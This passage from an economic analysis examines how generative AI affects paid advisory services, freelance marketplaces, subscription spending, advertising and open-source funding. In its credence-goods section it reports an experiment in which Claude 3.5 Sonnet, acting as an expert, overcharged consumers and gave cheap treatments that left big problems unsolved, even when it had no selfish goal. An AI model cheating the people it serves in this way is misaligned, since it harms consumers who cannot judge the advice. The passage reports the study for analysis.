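Trend.at also reported that the company had raised its growth forecast for the year from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9%. Much of the increase may come from removing a weaker business rather than from stronger demand, because the new forecast leaves out Global Print, in which Thomson Reuters sold a 51% stake on 1 October, and the forecast for the three professional divisions didn't change. Leaving out Global Print also complicates comparisons with the years before ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters revised its 2025 figures to exclude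 it, but its reports from 2022 and earlier include it. Unless an analyst removes it from those too, growth will seem to have sped up more since 2022 than it really has.

Thomson Reuters' AI products haven't obviously hurt its margins. Its adjusted EBITDA margin, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, was 35.5%, compared with 35.8% a year before. But this measure excludes the cost of building software, which companies spread over several years as amortization. Thomson Reuters reported higher amortization, and its free cash flow fell 23%, partly because of higher capital spending. Operating profit also fell 22%, but mostly because a one-off gain had raised the 2025 figure.

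Chief executive Steve Hasker called customers' use of CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI assistant for lawyers, "very encouraging". He was describing use, not revenue, and a customer may use the assistant heavily because it comes with a subscription they already had.

RELX, Wolters Kluwer and Gartner sell similar services but have different amounts of exclusive data, so one company can't represent the whole industry. Gartner sells analysis and advice about technology, which probably overlaps more with what a general assistant can write than a database of rulings does.

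### Advice that buyers can't judge

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge the service even afterwards. For example, someone whose mechanic replaced a gearbox may never learn whether the old one could have been repaired. Much medical, legal and financial advice is also a credence good.

The seller can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment is providing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment is providing more than the problem needs, and overcharging is billing for more than the seller provided. A buyer who expects cheating may stay away, even when an honest expert could have helped. So advisers need buyers' trust as well as good knowledge to stay in business.

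Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested what happens to that trust when AI takes the expert's place. In each round of his game, four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the consumer, while a consumer who visits no expert gets 1.6. The expert always diagnoses the problem correctly, then chooses between a treatment that costs 6 and solves either problem and one that costs 2 and solves only small ones. Experts post their prices in advance, and nobody meets again, so reputation plays no part.

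Erlei compared three sets of rules. Under the first, experts can do and charge what they like. Under the second, verifiability, they have to charge the posted price of the treatment they give. Under the third, liability, they have to solve the problem.

With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, p. The cheap treatment works half the time, so a consumer who foresees the expert's behavior expects to get 5 − p. Because prices are whole numbers, that beats 1.6 only if p is 3 or less. Competing experts should therefore charge 3, which gives them a profit of 1 and consumers 2. Under liability, a consumer is sure to get 10 − p. Competition should push the price down to 5, so consumers get 5 and experts still make 1.

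About 300 Americans on each side played the game over the internet for real money. Erlei then replaced the human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, which he told to maximize the earnings of the person it played for. The consumers knew they were dealing with an AI. In the table, efficiency is the income of everyone in a group as a share of the most they could have earned:

| Rules | Efficiency, human experts | Efficiency, AI experts | Consumers' share of income, human experts | Consumers' share of income, AI experts |
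|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | 70% | 41% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 73% | 56% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 66% | 38% |

The consumers' shares come from Erlei's totals for each side. His totals for the human market add up to less than his efficiency figures imply, perhaps because some groups had too few consumers. The shares are therefore safer to compare than the totals.

With no rules, 66% of consumers went to a human expert, but only 44% went to the AI. The AI posted a higher price of 5 and always gave the cheap treatment, so a visit was worth 5 − 5 = 0 on average, less than staying away. Human experts had the same incentives, but only 15% to 20% of them overcharged.

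When experts were liable, consumers went to human and AI experts at the same rate, 78%. The AI solved their problems but charged 8 instead of the 5 that theory predicts, so it kept most of the gain. Its price fell to 6 when Erlei added 300 records of simulated AI markets to its instructions, and the consumers' share of income rose to 69%.

The AI's behavior was more worrying when its instructions included records of human play. Under the verifiability rule, it then charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. Its margin was 2 on either, so it had no apparent reason to cheat. Consumers came to it as often as they did to humans, but it gave everyone the cheap treatment, which left all the big problems unsolved.

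In a final experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI, and a large majority did. Some experts could also choose the AI's goal, such as maximizing their own earnings or the combined earnings of both sides. With no rules, 80% of consumers went to an expert when they could see the chosen goal, compared with 66% when they couldn't. The share of experts who picked a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11% when consumers could see the goal. But experts with no rules earned most when their AI was self-interested and its goal was hidden, so they are unlikely to disclose such goals unless required to.

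The experiment tested honesty rather than skill, since every diagnosis was correct. It used one model, now two years old, which Erlei had told to be selfish. The model still tended to cheat in simulations where he gave it no goal, so the instruction doesn't fully explain its behavior. Real law firms and clinics have reputations to protect, which should make them more honest than strangers in a one-off game, whether or not they use AI.

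The liability result matters most for judging whether AI can replace a paid adviser. Consumers didn't avoid the AI when someone had to put things right. If they behave the same way outside the game, advisers are protected from replacement mainly because they accept responsibility and AI assistants don't. An AI company that offered a guarantee, or an insurer that covered the AI's mistakes, could remove much of that protection even if the AI didn't improve.

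ChatGPT also differs from Erlei's AI expert because it usually doesn't sell the treatment it recommends. In the game, a consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6, and a free assistant that solves some problems would raise that figure. With no rules, selfish experts can profitably offer consumers at most 2, so consumers would leave the market for an assistant worth slightly more than that. Under liability, experts can offer 5, so the assistant would have to be worth more than 5 out of a possible 10. By this reasoning, advisers whom clients already distrust are most at risk.

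### Using AI in place of lawyers, doctors and financial advisers

Many people ask AI assistants for advice. Erlei cites consumer reports from 2024 in which 62% to 74% of Gen Z and millennial Americans said they use generative AI to manage their finances. Cleo AI, one of the companies behind the reports, makes an AI budgeting app.

Such surveys would be more useful if they also asked what people would have done without the assistant and what they did afterwards. Suppose 100 people ask an AI assistant about a dispute with a landlord. Without it, 30 would have hired a lawyer. After using it, 10 of those 30 decide not to, while the other 20 hire one anyway and arrive better prepared. Of the 70 who would not have hired a lawyer, 5 learn that they have a strong case and hire one as a result. All 100 people used AI, but the number of lawyers' clients falls only from 30 to 25. Lawyers might also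 earn less from the 20 who arrive prepared if they charge by the hour.

People who use both AI and a professional may not gain as much as they hope. Erlei mentions a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) in which letting customers diagnose their own problem didn't improve the service they got, while online ratings did. A patient who brings a chatbot's diagnosis to the clinic may also get the same treatment at the same price. Acting on AI advice without a professional can go badly too. Erlei lists court cases in which people relied on material from AI, sometimes to their detriment, including a British tax appeal, *Harber v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, and the American case against Michael Cohen.

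### Freelance marketplaces

The clearest losses in paid human help are on Fiverr, a marketplace where people buy small jobs such as logos, translations and short videos from freelancers. Malo and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Fiverr's active buyers fell 21.9% in a year and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5%. At Upwork, which has more large clients and longer contracts, active clients fell 4.1% and the value of work sold fell 3.6%. Both sets of figures are from the second quarter.

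Like the services that AI hurt first, Fiverr has many jobs that end with one delivery and many buyers who find it through a search engine. It is a fairer test than Duolingo or Chegg because its largest losses came later. However, Malo and colleagues note that much of the fall in both marketplaces' share prices began before coding agents arrived.

AI could have caused these losses in two ways. Buyers may be asking an assistant to make the logo, or they may still want a freelancer but no longer reach Fiverr because Google sends fewer people there. Fiverr's management blames both. In July the company cut its forecast, and Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) describes its turn towards more complex projects. By October it was restructuring its site for what its chief executive calls an upheaval in internet search, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search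 Erodes* (2026). Comparing kinds of work would help separate the two causes, because lost search traffic should hurt plumbing advice and logo design about equally, while a better image generator should hurt only logo design.

According to Malo and colleagues, a difference-in-differences comparison by Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that demand for freelance work that is easy to automate fell relative to demand for work that needs manual skills. The comparison doesn't show what happened to the lost jobs. Clients may have done the work themselves with AI, given it to an employee who uses AI, or dropped it.

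Fiverr's total revenue looks healthier than its marketplace. The company took in $90.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than its July forecast, with help from its services business (Edgeman, 2026, *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). But management expects the pressure on marketplace traffic to last into 2027. A year earlier, Fiverr (2025) had said that investment in AI and in larger clients would "reaccelerate marketplace growth".

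Both companies point out that the average customer now spends more, but the average can also rise because small customers leave. For example, a marketplace with 50 clients who spend $50 a year and 50 who spend $500 has an average of $275. If 22 of the small clients leave, the average rises 23% to about $338, although total spending falls 4%. Upwork (2026) reported a record $5,418 per active client in the third quarter, up 8% on the year, and some of that increase could come from small clients leaving. But its contracts worth $100,000 or more also rose 7%, which suggests that large clients are spending more.

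AI increases demand for some freelancers. Upwork's clients spent $112 million in the quarter on people with AI skills, up 55%, as companies paid for help using AI. That was about an eighth of the $914 million of work sold on the site. Since August, AI assistants have also been able to search for freelancers and draft job posts on Upwork. The value of work that began this way more than doubled in October, though from almost nothing, because the service was so new.

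## Measuring what people will pay for AI and for other digital subscriptions

Most people who switched to a chatbot for homework or small design jobs paid nothing for it. An AI company can therefore be very useful to its users and still lose money on them, while the paid services they left lose revenue. To judge either business, an analyst needs to know what people would pay for its service.

Researchers can ask people the most they would pay for a product, which is called their willingness to pay. They can offer people money to stop using a product, which measures willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give it up. Or they can use bank or company records to count the payments people actually make.

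A hypothetical student uses the free version of ChatGPT every day. She would refuse $50 to go without AI for a month, and she says she would pay $12 a month for a better plan, but she pays nothing. Her answers are consistent because the first measures the value of AI compared with no AI, and the second measures the value of a paid plan compared with a free one. OpenAI's survival depends mostly on how many people like her start paying.

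The measures also differ because income limits how much people can pay for a service but not how much they can ask for to give it up, and because people tend to want more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Payments are imperfect evidence of value too, since some people forget to cancel and others have an employer who pays.

### What people would take to give up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured willingness to accept among American adults who use generative AI. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The offers were hypothetical.

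The share of people who refuse each sum forms a demand curve. The median is the sum that half of users would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cut off at $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
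| American AI users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, but on either figure it rose several-fold.)

The $172 billion total is 115.3 million users × $124.50 a month × 12 months. The number of users is 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64, so it leaves out older users, although the survey included them. Higher valuations account for $31 billion of the $56 billion increase and extra users for $19 billion. The remaining $5 billion comes from the extra users also having the higher valuation.

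Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025 and conclude that users get most of the value. That is very likely right, but the $172 billion is fragile because so much of it comes from a small group. About 12% of people refused even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean.

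The estimate therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. A curve of the same form that matches the published mean and median for March 2026 gives a mean of about $65 with a $200 cut-off and about $200 with a $1,000 cut-off. The total would then range from about $90 billion to $280 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cut-off conservative, since some people would surely want more than $500. But someone who turns down $500 in a three-minute survey may just dislike the idea, and might reconsider if the money were real.

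They accept that hypothetical answers may be biased, but argue that the bias is probably similar in every wave, so the change over time is more reliable than the level. Paying some participants to stay off AI and checking that they did would be a better test.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since run a third wave. Its *What is generative AI worth?* puts consumer surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% higher than a year earlier. But value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all the growth since March came from new users. Value per user can fall even if no one values AI less. For example, if 100 people value it at $125 each and 10 newcomers value it at $60 each, the average falls to about $119.

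### What the gap between mean and median means for pricing

The median user would give up every AI tool for $11.40 a month, less than the $20 that one subscription usually costs. The mean is eleven times higher because a minority value AI very highly. The table uses the same fitted curve as above. Its figures are upper limits because they assume that people would pay as much to keep AI as they would require to give it up, and that a single company sells all AI.

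| Monthly price | Users who would pay | Income per user |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 54% | $4 |
| $20 | 44% | $9 |
| $100 | 29% | $29 |
| $200 | 24% | $47 |

Such a seller would earn far more by charging a few people a high price than by charging most people a low one. It can't do both with a single price, so offering several plans makes sense. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* lists ChatGPT plans at $8, $20 and $100 a month.

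AI companies can't charge prices near these figures because they compete with one another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools didn't value it significantly more than people who used one. Both results suggest that the tools are close substitutes. Someone who would refuse $200 to give up all AI might give up ChatGPT alone for almost nothing, because they could use Gemini for free.

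The same reasoning applies to any paid service. If a survey found that lawyers would want $1,000 to give up legal research tools for a month, that would be weak evidence of what one vendor can charge.

### What households actually pay

Bank records show far fewer people paying than the Stanford curve suggests. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of the bank's households paid for AI services in early 2026. The median payment in February was $20 a month. About 60% of paying households spent $20 or less and 7% spent more than $100.

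*Consumer Health Check* (2026) used card records from PNC, another American bank. In January 2026, 3.0% of households in the top third by income had an AI subscription, as did 1.3% in the middle third and 0.6% in the bottom third, an average of a little under 2%. The shares had more than doubled in a year, and household spending on these subscriptions had risen 150%. By comparison, PNC's economist told CBS News that roughly 25% of American consumers pay for streaming.

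Surveys give much higher figures than the banks. According to Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free* (2026), 22% of consumers in American homes with internet access said in the second quarter of 2026 that they used a paid version of an AI tool. In the Stanford survey in March, 25.5% of AI users said they had a paid subscription, which is about 14% of working-age adults if 56% of them use AI.

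Some of the gap arises because both surveys count people whose employer pays, while Bank of America excludes corporate cards. The banks probably also miss some personal payments. Bank of America identifies AI payments by the merchant's name, so a subscription bought through a phone's app store may appear as a payment to Apple or Google. AI bundled with cloud storage or office software is hard to identify for the same reason.

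OpenAI's subscriber count suggests that these gaps are large. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so 3% would be about 4 million. OpenAI alone had more than 50 million consumer subscribers worldwide in February 2026, and probably more than 4 million of them live in the United States. The surveys may instead overstate how many people pay, since people who join online panels tend to be keen on technology.

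At a briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying subscribers out of about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That is roughly 70% more than in February, when it had about 50 million consumer subscribers and, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, more than 9 million paying business users. Faisal points out that the February subscriber figure covered only consumer plans, while the new one includes business plans, so comparing the two directly would overstate the growth as a doubling.

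These shares are not comparable until an analyst knows what each one is a share of:

| Source | Share paying | Of whom | Employer-paid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNC, January 2026 | about 2% | The bank's American households | Mostly excluded |
| Bank of America Institute, early 2026 | about 3% | The bank's American households | Excluded |
| OpenAI, December 2026 | about 8% | Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | Included |
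| Parks Associates, second quarter of 2026 | 22% | Consumers in American homes with internet | Included |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, March 2026 | 25.5% | American adults who use AI | Included |

The share was higher still, at 35%, among students who cancelled Chegg in 2024–25, but they were already used to paying for study help.

The most useful figures for judging whether a company will survive are how many people pay, how much, and for how long. Bank of America's research arm estimates that the American consumer market for AI could reach $75 billion a year. At $20 a month, that would take about 310 million subscriptions, or one and a half for every American aged 18 to 64. Reaching $75 billion would therefore require much higher prices, several subscriptions per person, or substantial income from other sources.

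### Turning free users into paying ones

Recon Analytics (2026), a consultancy, asked 24,984 Americans who mainly use the free version of ChatGPT what they would pay for it. People who used it several times a day said they would pay $11.80 a month on average, and 18% said they would never pay. People who used it a few times a month said they would pay $4.92 on average, and 38% said they would never pay. If those averages count the people who would never pay as zero, the rest would pay an average of about $14 and $8, respectively.

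These answers look promising for an $8 plan, but OpenAI introduced a plan at about that price in 2026, and the people in this survey were still on the free version. Some may not have heard of the plan yet, since the survey ended in April. Others may have meant that they would pay $11.80 for something better than the $8 plan, or may not really have been willing to pay that much. An analyst should treat stated willingness to pay as an upper limit until some of these people have paid.

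Use matters more than income in what people would pay for AI, at least among free users. Recon Analytics found that in households earning more than $100,000, heavy users would pay $15.17 and casual users $5.09. In the Stanford survey, frequency of use was the strongest predictor of value. Selling to rich people who rarely use AI therefore looks like a poor strategy.

Retention is harder to judge than the banks' figures suggest, because averages for current subscribers leave out people who have cancelled. PNC reported that households with an AI subscription had kept it for an average of 7.5 months in a row, up from 4.4 months at the start of 2024, and CBS News took this as a sign of low churn. But if 100 people sign up in January, 60 cancel in February and the other 40 stay through August, the average for current subscribers in August is eight months, the same as if nobody had cancelled.

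Recon Analytics reports that 71% of paying ChatGPT users and 74% of paying Claude users still pay after six months. If people keep leaving at the same rate, ChatGPT loses about 5.5% of its subscribers a month, or about half in a year. Microsoft's Copilot keeps 92%, but Recon Analytics explains that most Copilot subscribers are employees who can't cancel their employer's license.

### Whether AI subscriptions displace other subscriptions

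A household might cancel a newspaper or streaming service because its budget is fixed and it needs the money for an AI subscription, or because it finds that the AI assistant does the same job.

Total subscription spending shows no sign of being held back by a tight budget. According to Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026), spending on subscriptions other than utilities rose 7.7% in the year to July 2026, faster than overall spending. Entertainment and retail subscriptions grew by about 10% or more in every age group.

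News is harder to assess, because Bank of America puts newspapers, magazines, audiobooks and AI in one category, "reading and information". That category is only 7% of subscription spending, but it is growing fastest, by 61% among Gen Z (people born after 1995) and 51% among younger millennials. Either of these invented splits would fit a category of that size that grew by 44% in all:

| For every $100 of subscription spending in the first year | First year | Second year, reading grows | Second year, reading shrinks |
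|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1.50 | $3.50 | $4.20 |
| Newspapers, magazines and audiobooks | $3.70 | $4.00 | $3.30 |
| Reading and information | $5.20 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

Spending on reading rises 8% in one case and falls 11% in the other. PNC's 150% growth in AI spending is between the two cases, so it doesn't rule out either.

Individual publishers' results don't settle whether AI is replacing paid subscriptions. The *New York Times* was still adding digital subscribers in late 2026, but it also sells games and recipes, and readers could be moving to it from weaker papers. Surveys of whether people pay for any online news can miss cancellations, because someone who drops two of their three subscriptions still counts as paying.

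Bank of America could answer part of the question, whether households that buy AI go on to cancel newspapers, with data it already has. It could split the category by merchant, find the month in which each household first paid for AI, and compare the change in that household's news payments after that month with the change among households that started paying later. Researchers used the same method, difference-in-differences, on searches.

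It would still miss everyone who replaces a newspaper with a free assistant. To include them, a researcher could give paid AI plans to a random half of a group of news subscribers, record how much both halves use AI, free or paid, and track their renewals. This would take a year or more, because many people subscribe by the year and a change of mind shows up only at renewal. The experiment would measure the effect of better AI only on people who already pay for news. Young people who never subscribe may matter more to publishers, as new students did to Chegg.

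### Advertising or subscription

OpenAI began showing ads to free ChatGPT users in February 2026, while Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of them. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. For each question from a free user, the company answers with or without an ad. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival.

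Users' good experience accumulates with ad-free answers, which makes them more likely to stay. A user subscribes once that experience passes a threshold that depends on the price. Ads bring in money immediately but make users more likely to leave for good, though they can also push some people to subscribe sooner.

The company should show an ad if

R × P ≥ d × (F − A),

where R is the ad income if the user reads the answer, P is the chance that they read it, F and A are the user's expected future value after an ad-free answer and after one with an ad, and d is the weight the company gives to the future. The cost of running the model doesn't appear because both answers cost the same to produce.

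In an invented example, an ad earns 3 cents if the user reads it, which has an 80% chance of happening, so showing the ad is worth 2.4 cents. A subscriber brings in $12 a month after costs, and the company values next month's income at 99% of this month's. In the basic model subscribers never cancel, so each one is worth $12 ÷ 0.01 = $1,200. If an ad-free answer raises a casual user's chance of subscribing by 1 in 40,000, that increase is worth 3 cents, which is more than the ad is worth, so the company should leave out the ad.

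If subscribers instead cancel at 5.5% a month, as Recon Analytics' figure for ChatGPT implies, each is worth only about $185. The same ad-free answer is then worth less than half a cent for the casual user, so the company should show the ad. For a heavy user whose chance of subscribing rises by 1 in 5,000, the answer is still worth 3.7 cents, so the company should leave the ad out. Zhang and colleagues show that their main argument still holds if subscribers can cancel, but churn can change the decision for a large share of users.

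They also find that ads become less worthwhile when rivals improve, because users can leave more easily. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that competition widens the long-term advantage of ad-free answers. In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads on every answer brought in more money early but left fewer users and subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later didn't recover the loss. Because the users are simulated, these results show how the trade-off works but don't measure its size for ChatGPT.

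Recon Analytics reaches a similar conclusion from its survey, arguing that ads annoy the heavy users who are most likely to subscribe and earn little from casual users who would never have paid. But the share of heavy free users who say they would never pay didn't change after the ads began. Among casual users it rose from 28.8% to 36.8% in a year, which Recon Analytics treats as a warning. The rise could also be a sign of success, because free users who decide to pay leave the group and the least willing remain.

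Ads in free assistants affect competing paid services in two opposite ways. They make the free product a little worse, which helps paid services, just as the effort of checking answers does. In the earlier example of a seller facing a free rival of quality 0.4, an annoyance worth 0.05 to each user would raise the seller's revenue from 0.15 to 0.176, almost enough to cover its fixed cost of 0.18. But ads also bring in money that helps the free product stay free and improve. If the rival used that money to raise its quality to 0.5, the seller's revenue would fall back to about 0.15.

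## Checking whether AI weakens the sources it draws on

A free assistant depends partly on the people whose work it replaces. When ChatGPT explains a tax rule or fixes a program, it draws on articles, forum answers and code that people published to gain visitors, subscribers or a reputation. If AI answers reduce those rewards, people may publish less, and the answers may get worse. Anyone who predicts that an assistant will replace a news site should therefore ask whether the assistant could still provide the news after the site closed.

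### The loop and where it could break

The feared loop has four steps:

1. An assistant or AI Overview answers a question using a source.
2. Fewer people visit the source, so its makers earn less.
3. The makers produce less, or put their work behind a paywall.
4. AI companies have less new material, and their answers get worse.

If the answers get bad enough, people might go back to the sources, but only to those still open.

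The evidence for the second step is strong for some sites. AI Overviews cut clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appear, and Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker, and in programming the fourth hasn't visibly happened. As new questions on Stack Overflow declined, the length of the benchmark tasks that leading coding agents can complete doubled about every 129 days, according to Malo and colleagues.

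One likely reason is that a computer can check code. An AI company can have a model attempt thousands of programming tasks, keep the attempts that pass the tests and train the next model on them, which is called training on synthetic data. This works much less well for news, because a computer can't work out what a town council decided last night. AI companies could hire reporters and experts themselves, but they have little reason to pay for material they can still collect for free.

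Licensing could also break the loop, though it has a free-rider problem. Suppose a local news site costs $1 million a year to run and its reporting is worth $300,000 a year to each of five AI companies. Together they gain $1.5 million a year, more than the site costs, but no single company would pay the whole cost, and each would rather let the other four pay. The site can collect only if it can keep companies that don't pay from using its reporting.

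### What happened to news publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Publishers have tried to block AI crawlers. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies, and a website can list the ones it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. The file is only a request, and some AI crawlers rarely check it. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, measured how blocking affected the publishers' own traffic.

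Zhao and Berman studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Daily Mail*. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file to find when the site first blocked an AI crawler. Twenty-four of the sites did so, mostly in the second half of 2023. To measure traffic, they used estimates from the research firms SimilarWeb and Semrush, and desktop browsing records of American households from Comscore. Comscore records people's browsing, so a fall in its figures can't be due only to the loss of bot traffic.

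The sites blocked at different times, so Zhao and Berman could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. A site that blocked in December, for example, serves until then as a comparison for one that blocked in September. They measured each site's change in visits from the week before it blocked, and used only data from before May 2024, when AI Overviews arrived.

Over the first six weeks, visits fell by about 7%:

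| Traffic data | Change in weekly visits after blocking | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The three rows agree closely, but they aren't independent evidence because they all measure the same 24 decisions. An earlier draft put the loss much higher, at 23% of all visits and 14% of visits by people, and the paper's December 2025 abstract still gives those figures.

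Several checks support the result. Sites that later blocked had been moving in line with the others, and a recent fall in traffic didn't make a site more likely to block. Zhao and Berman also replaced the real blocking dates with random ones 50 times, and no draw produced as large a fall. Nineteen of the 24 sites changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around the time they blocked, and the other five made only minor changes.

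Zhao and Berman think a chatbot mentions a publisher less often once it can't read the site, so fewer people think of going there directly. They note that traffic losses before May 2024 were mainly in direct visits, while visits from search held steady. Sites that block chatbots also lose any links that AI products would have given them, but such links brought few visitors at the time.

It's hard to see how the first explanation could produce a 7% fall in six weeks. Almost every chatbot in 2023 answered from training data its maker had already collected, so blocking a crawler in September would barely have changed its answers by October. Chatbots also had few users. In the American browsing data from late 2024 described earlier, under 5% of households used ChatGPT in a given month. Even if all of them had stopped visiting a site, its visits would have fallen by about 5%, unless those households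 read far more news than average.

The true effect may be near the small end of the intervals. Or publishers may have changed other things when they blocked, such as tightening a paywall, which wouldn't show in robots.txt. At least three of the sites belong to News Corp, so a single decision for all of them would look like several separate cases. The comparison group is also small, because only six sites never blocked.

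The effect hasn't been shown for small publishers or over the long run. The estimate is about −3% for sites ranked 51 to 100 and slightly positive for those ranked 101 to 500, and neither differs reliably from zero. After about 20 weeks, the estimate for the large sites is still negative but no longer significant. A large publisher therefore has some reason to expect a small early loss from blocking, but there is no evidence either way for a local paper.

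The same study has some evidence on the third step of the loop, whether publishers produce less. Publishers' job advertisements for writers and editors fell more slowly than those for other staff after ChatGPT came out. Compared with large shopping sites, their pages gained buttons, forms and advertising technology much faster, while the part of each page marked as article text shrank by about 31% (a borderline significant result). That looks more like publishers trying to earn more from each remaining visitor than like newsrooms closing.

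### Open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change for free. Many of its maintainers earn something from it indirectly, because users who read the instructions notice the maintainer's name or paid product, and some of them buy the product or hire the maintainer. A coding agent picks and installs the code itself, so its user may never learn what it chose.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models how AI use affects open-source software. In the model, developers pay to build a package (a reusable piece of code) before they know how good it will be, then release it if the expected reward covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Users pick a package and use it either directly or through AI. Developers also use existing packages to build new ones, so a better stock of packages makes the next one cheaper to build.

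AI has two effects in this model. It makes every package more useful and cheaper to build on, and it removes the rewards that came from direct users. If v is the share of use that goes through AI, then

reward per user = old reward × (1 − v).

The first effect encourages developers and the second discourages them. With the values Koren and colleagues prefer and 70% of use going through AI, their formulas give these results:

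| | Before AI | 70% of use through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | 100 | 30 |
| Developers who start a project | 100 | 26 |
| Packages released | 100 | 30 |
| Average quality of released packages | 100 | 95 |
| Value to users | 100 | 64 |

Users end up worse off even though AI makes each package about 49% more useful. Nearly all the loss comes from packages that no longer exist, so the result depends heavily on how easily other packages can replace them. Koren and colleagues had no estimate of this for open source and borrowed one from video games. If packages were much easier to swap for one another (2.5 on the paper's scale instead of 1.5), the loss to users would be 9% instead of 36%. Koren and colleagues think the loss is probably larger than 36%, because a program that needs one particular package can't switch to another as easily as a player can switch games.

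Koren and colleagues stress that rewards have little room to fall. To keep as many developers starting projects as before, the reward per user can drop by at most 11%, so each AI user would have to bring in 84% of what a direct user does. But keeping the number of developers constant is a demanding standard, since AI lets users get more from fewer packages. By the same formulas, users would be as well off as before AI if the reward fell by about 45%, though each AI user would still have to bring in about 35% of what a direct user does.

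The model's weakest assumption is that all rewards come from direct use. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimating that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as staff time. A company that pays an engineer to maintain code it relies on will probably keep doing so even if nobody reads the manual. The model fits small, independent projects better. It also leaves out the extra work that AI creates for maintainers. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk, which volunteers still had to read.

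The paper is theoretical, with some supporting evidence. According to *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, Koren's group also ran experiments with six coding models and found that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the engagement that supports maintainers.

In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Whitacre (2026) replied that AI threatens one business model and not open source itself, which he describes as a way for communities to develop software. His main example is OpenClaw, a project built with coding agents that became one of the most popular on the code-hosting site GitHub within three months. He adds that agents let busy programmers contribute work they would not otherwise have had time for. However, one successful project is weak evidence about the thousands of minor packages in the model, and Whitacre, who helps run two schemes that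 raise money for maintainers, agrees that they need new sources of it.

### Tailwind

Both sides cite Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling websites. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, funded the work by selling website templates and other design products, which people discovered while reading the toolkit's online instructions. In January 2026 the company's founder, Adam Wathan, wrote that traffic to the instructions was down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%, although more people used Tailwind than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that he laid off three of his four engineers and blamed AI.

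Lost traffic probably explains only part of this. If sales had fallen in line with visits, revenue would be down 40%. It fell 80%, so each remaining visit brought in only a third as much as before, though Wathan gave no starting date for the revenue figure and the two periods may differ. A likely cause is that people who once bought a template now ask an agent to design the page. In that case, AI both kept potential customers from seeing Tailwind's products and replaced those products, and paying Tailwind for lost visits would have fixed only the first problem.

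Within two days of the announcement, Vercel, Google AI Studio and three other companies had promised sponsorship, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. The sponsorship wasn't a lasting solution, and on 9 September the team joined Shopify, whose online-shop software relies on Tailwind. Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, wrote that the toolkit would stay free and his team would keep maintaining it, but the paid products were closed to new customers.

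The business died but the source survived, much as Whitacre would expect. The loop broke because one large user found it worthwhile to pay for the whole project. Tailwind is installed more than 110 million times a week, and few packages are important enough to any one company for it to pay for them.

### Ways for sources to get paid

Some AI companies pay publishers to license their content. In 2024 News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 Amazon reportedly agreed to pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of the *Times*'s revenue.

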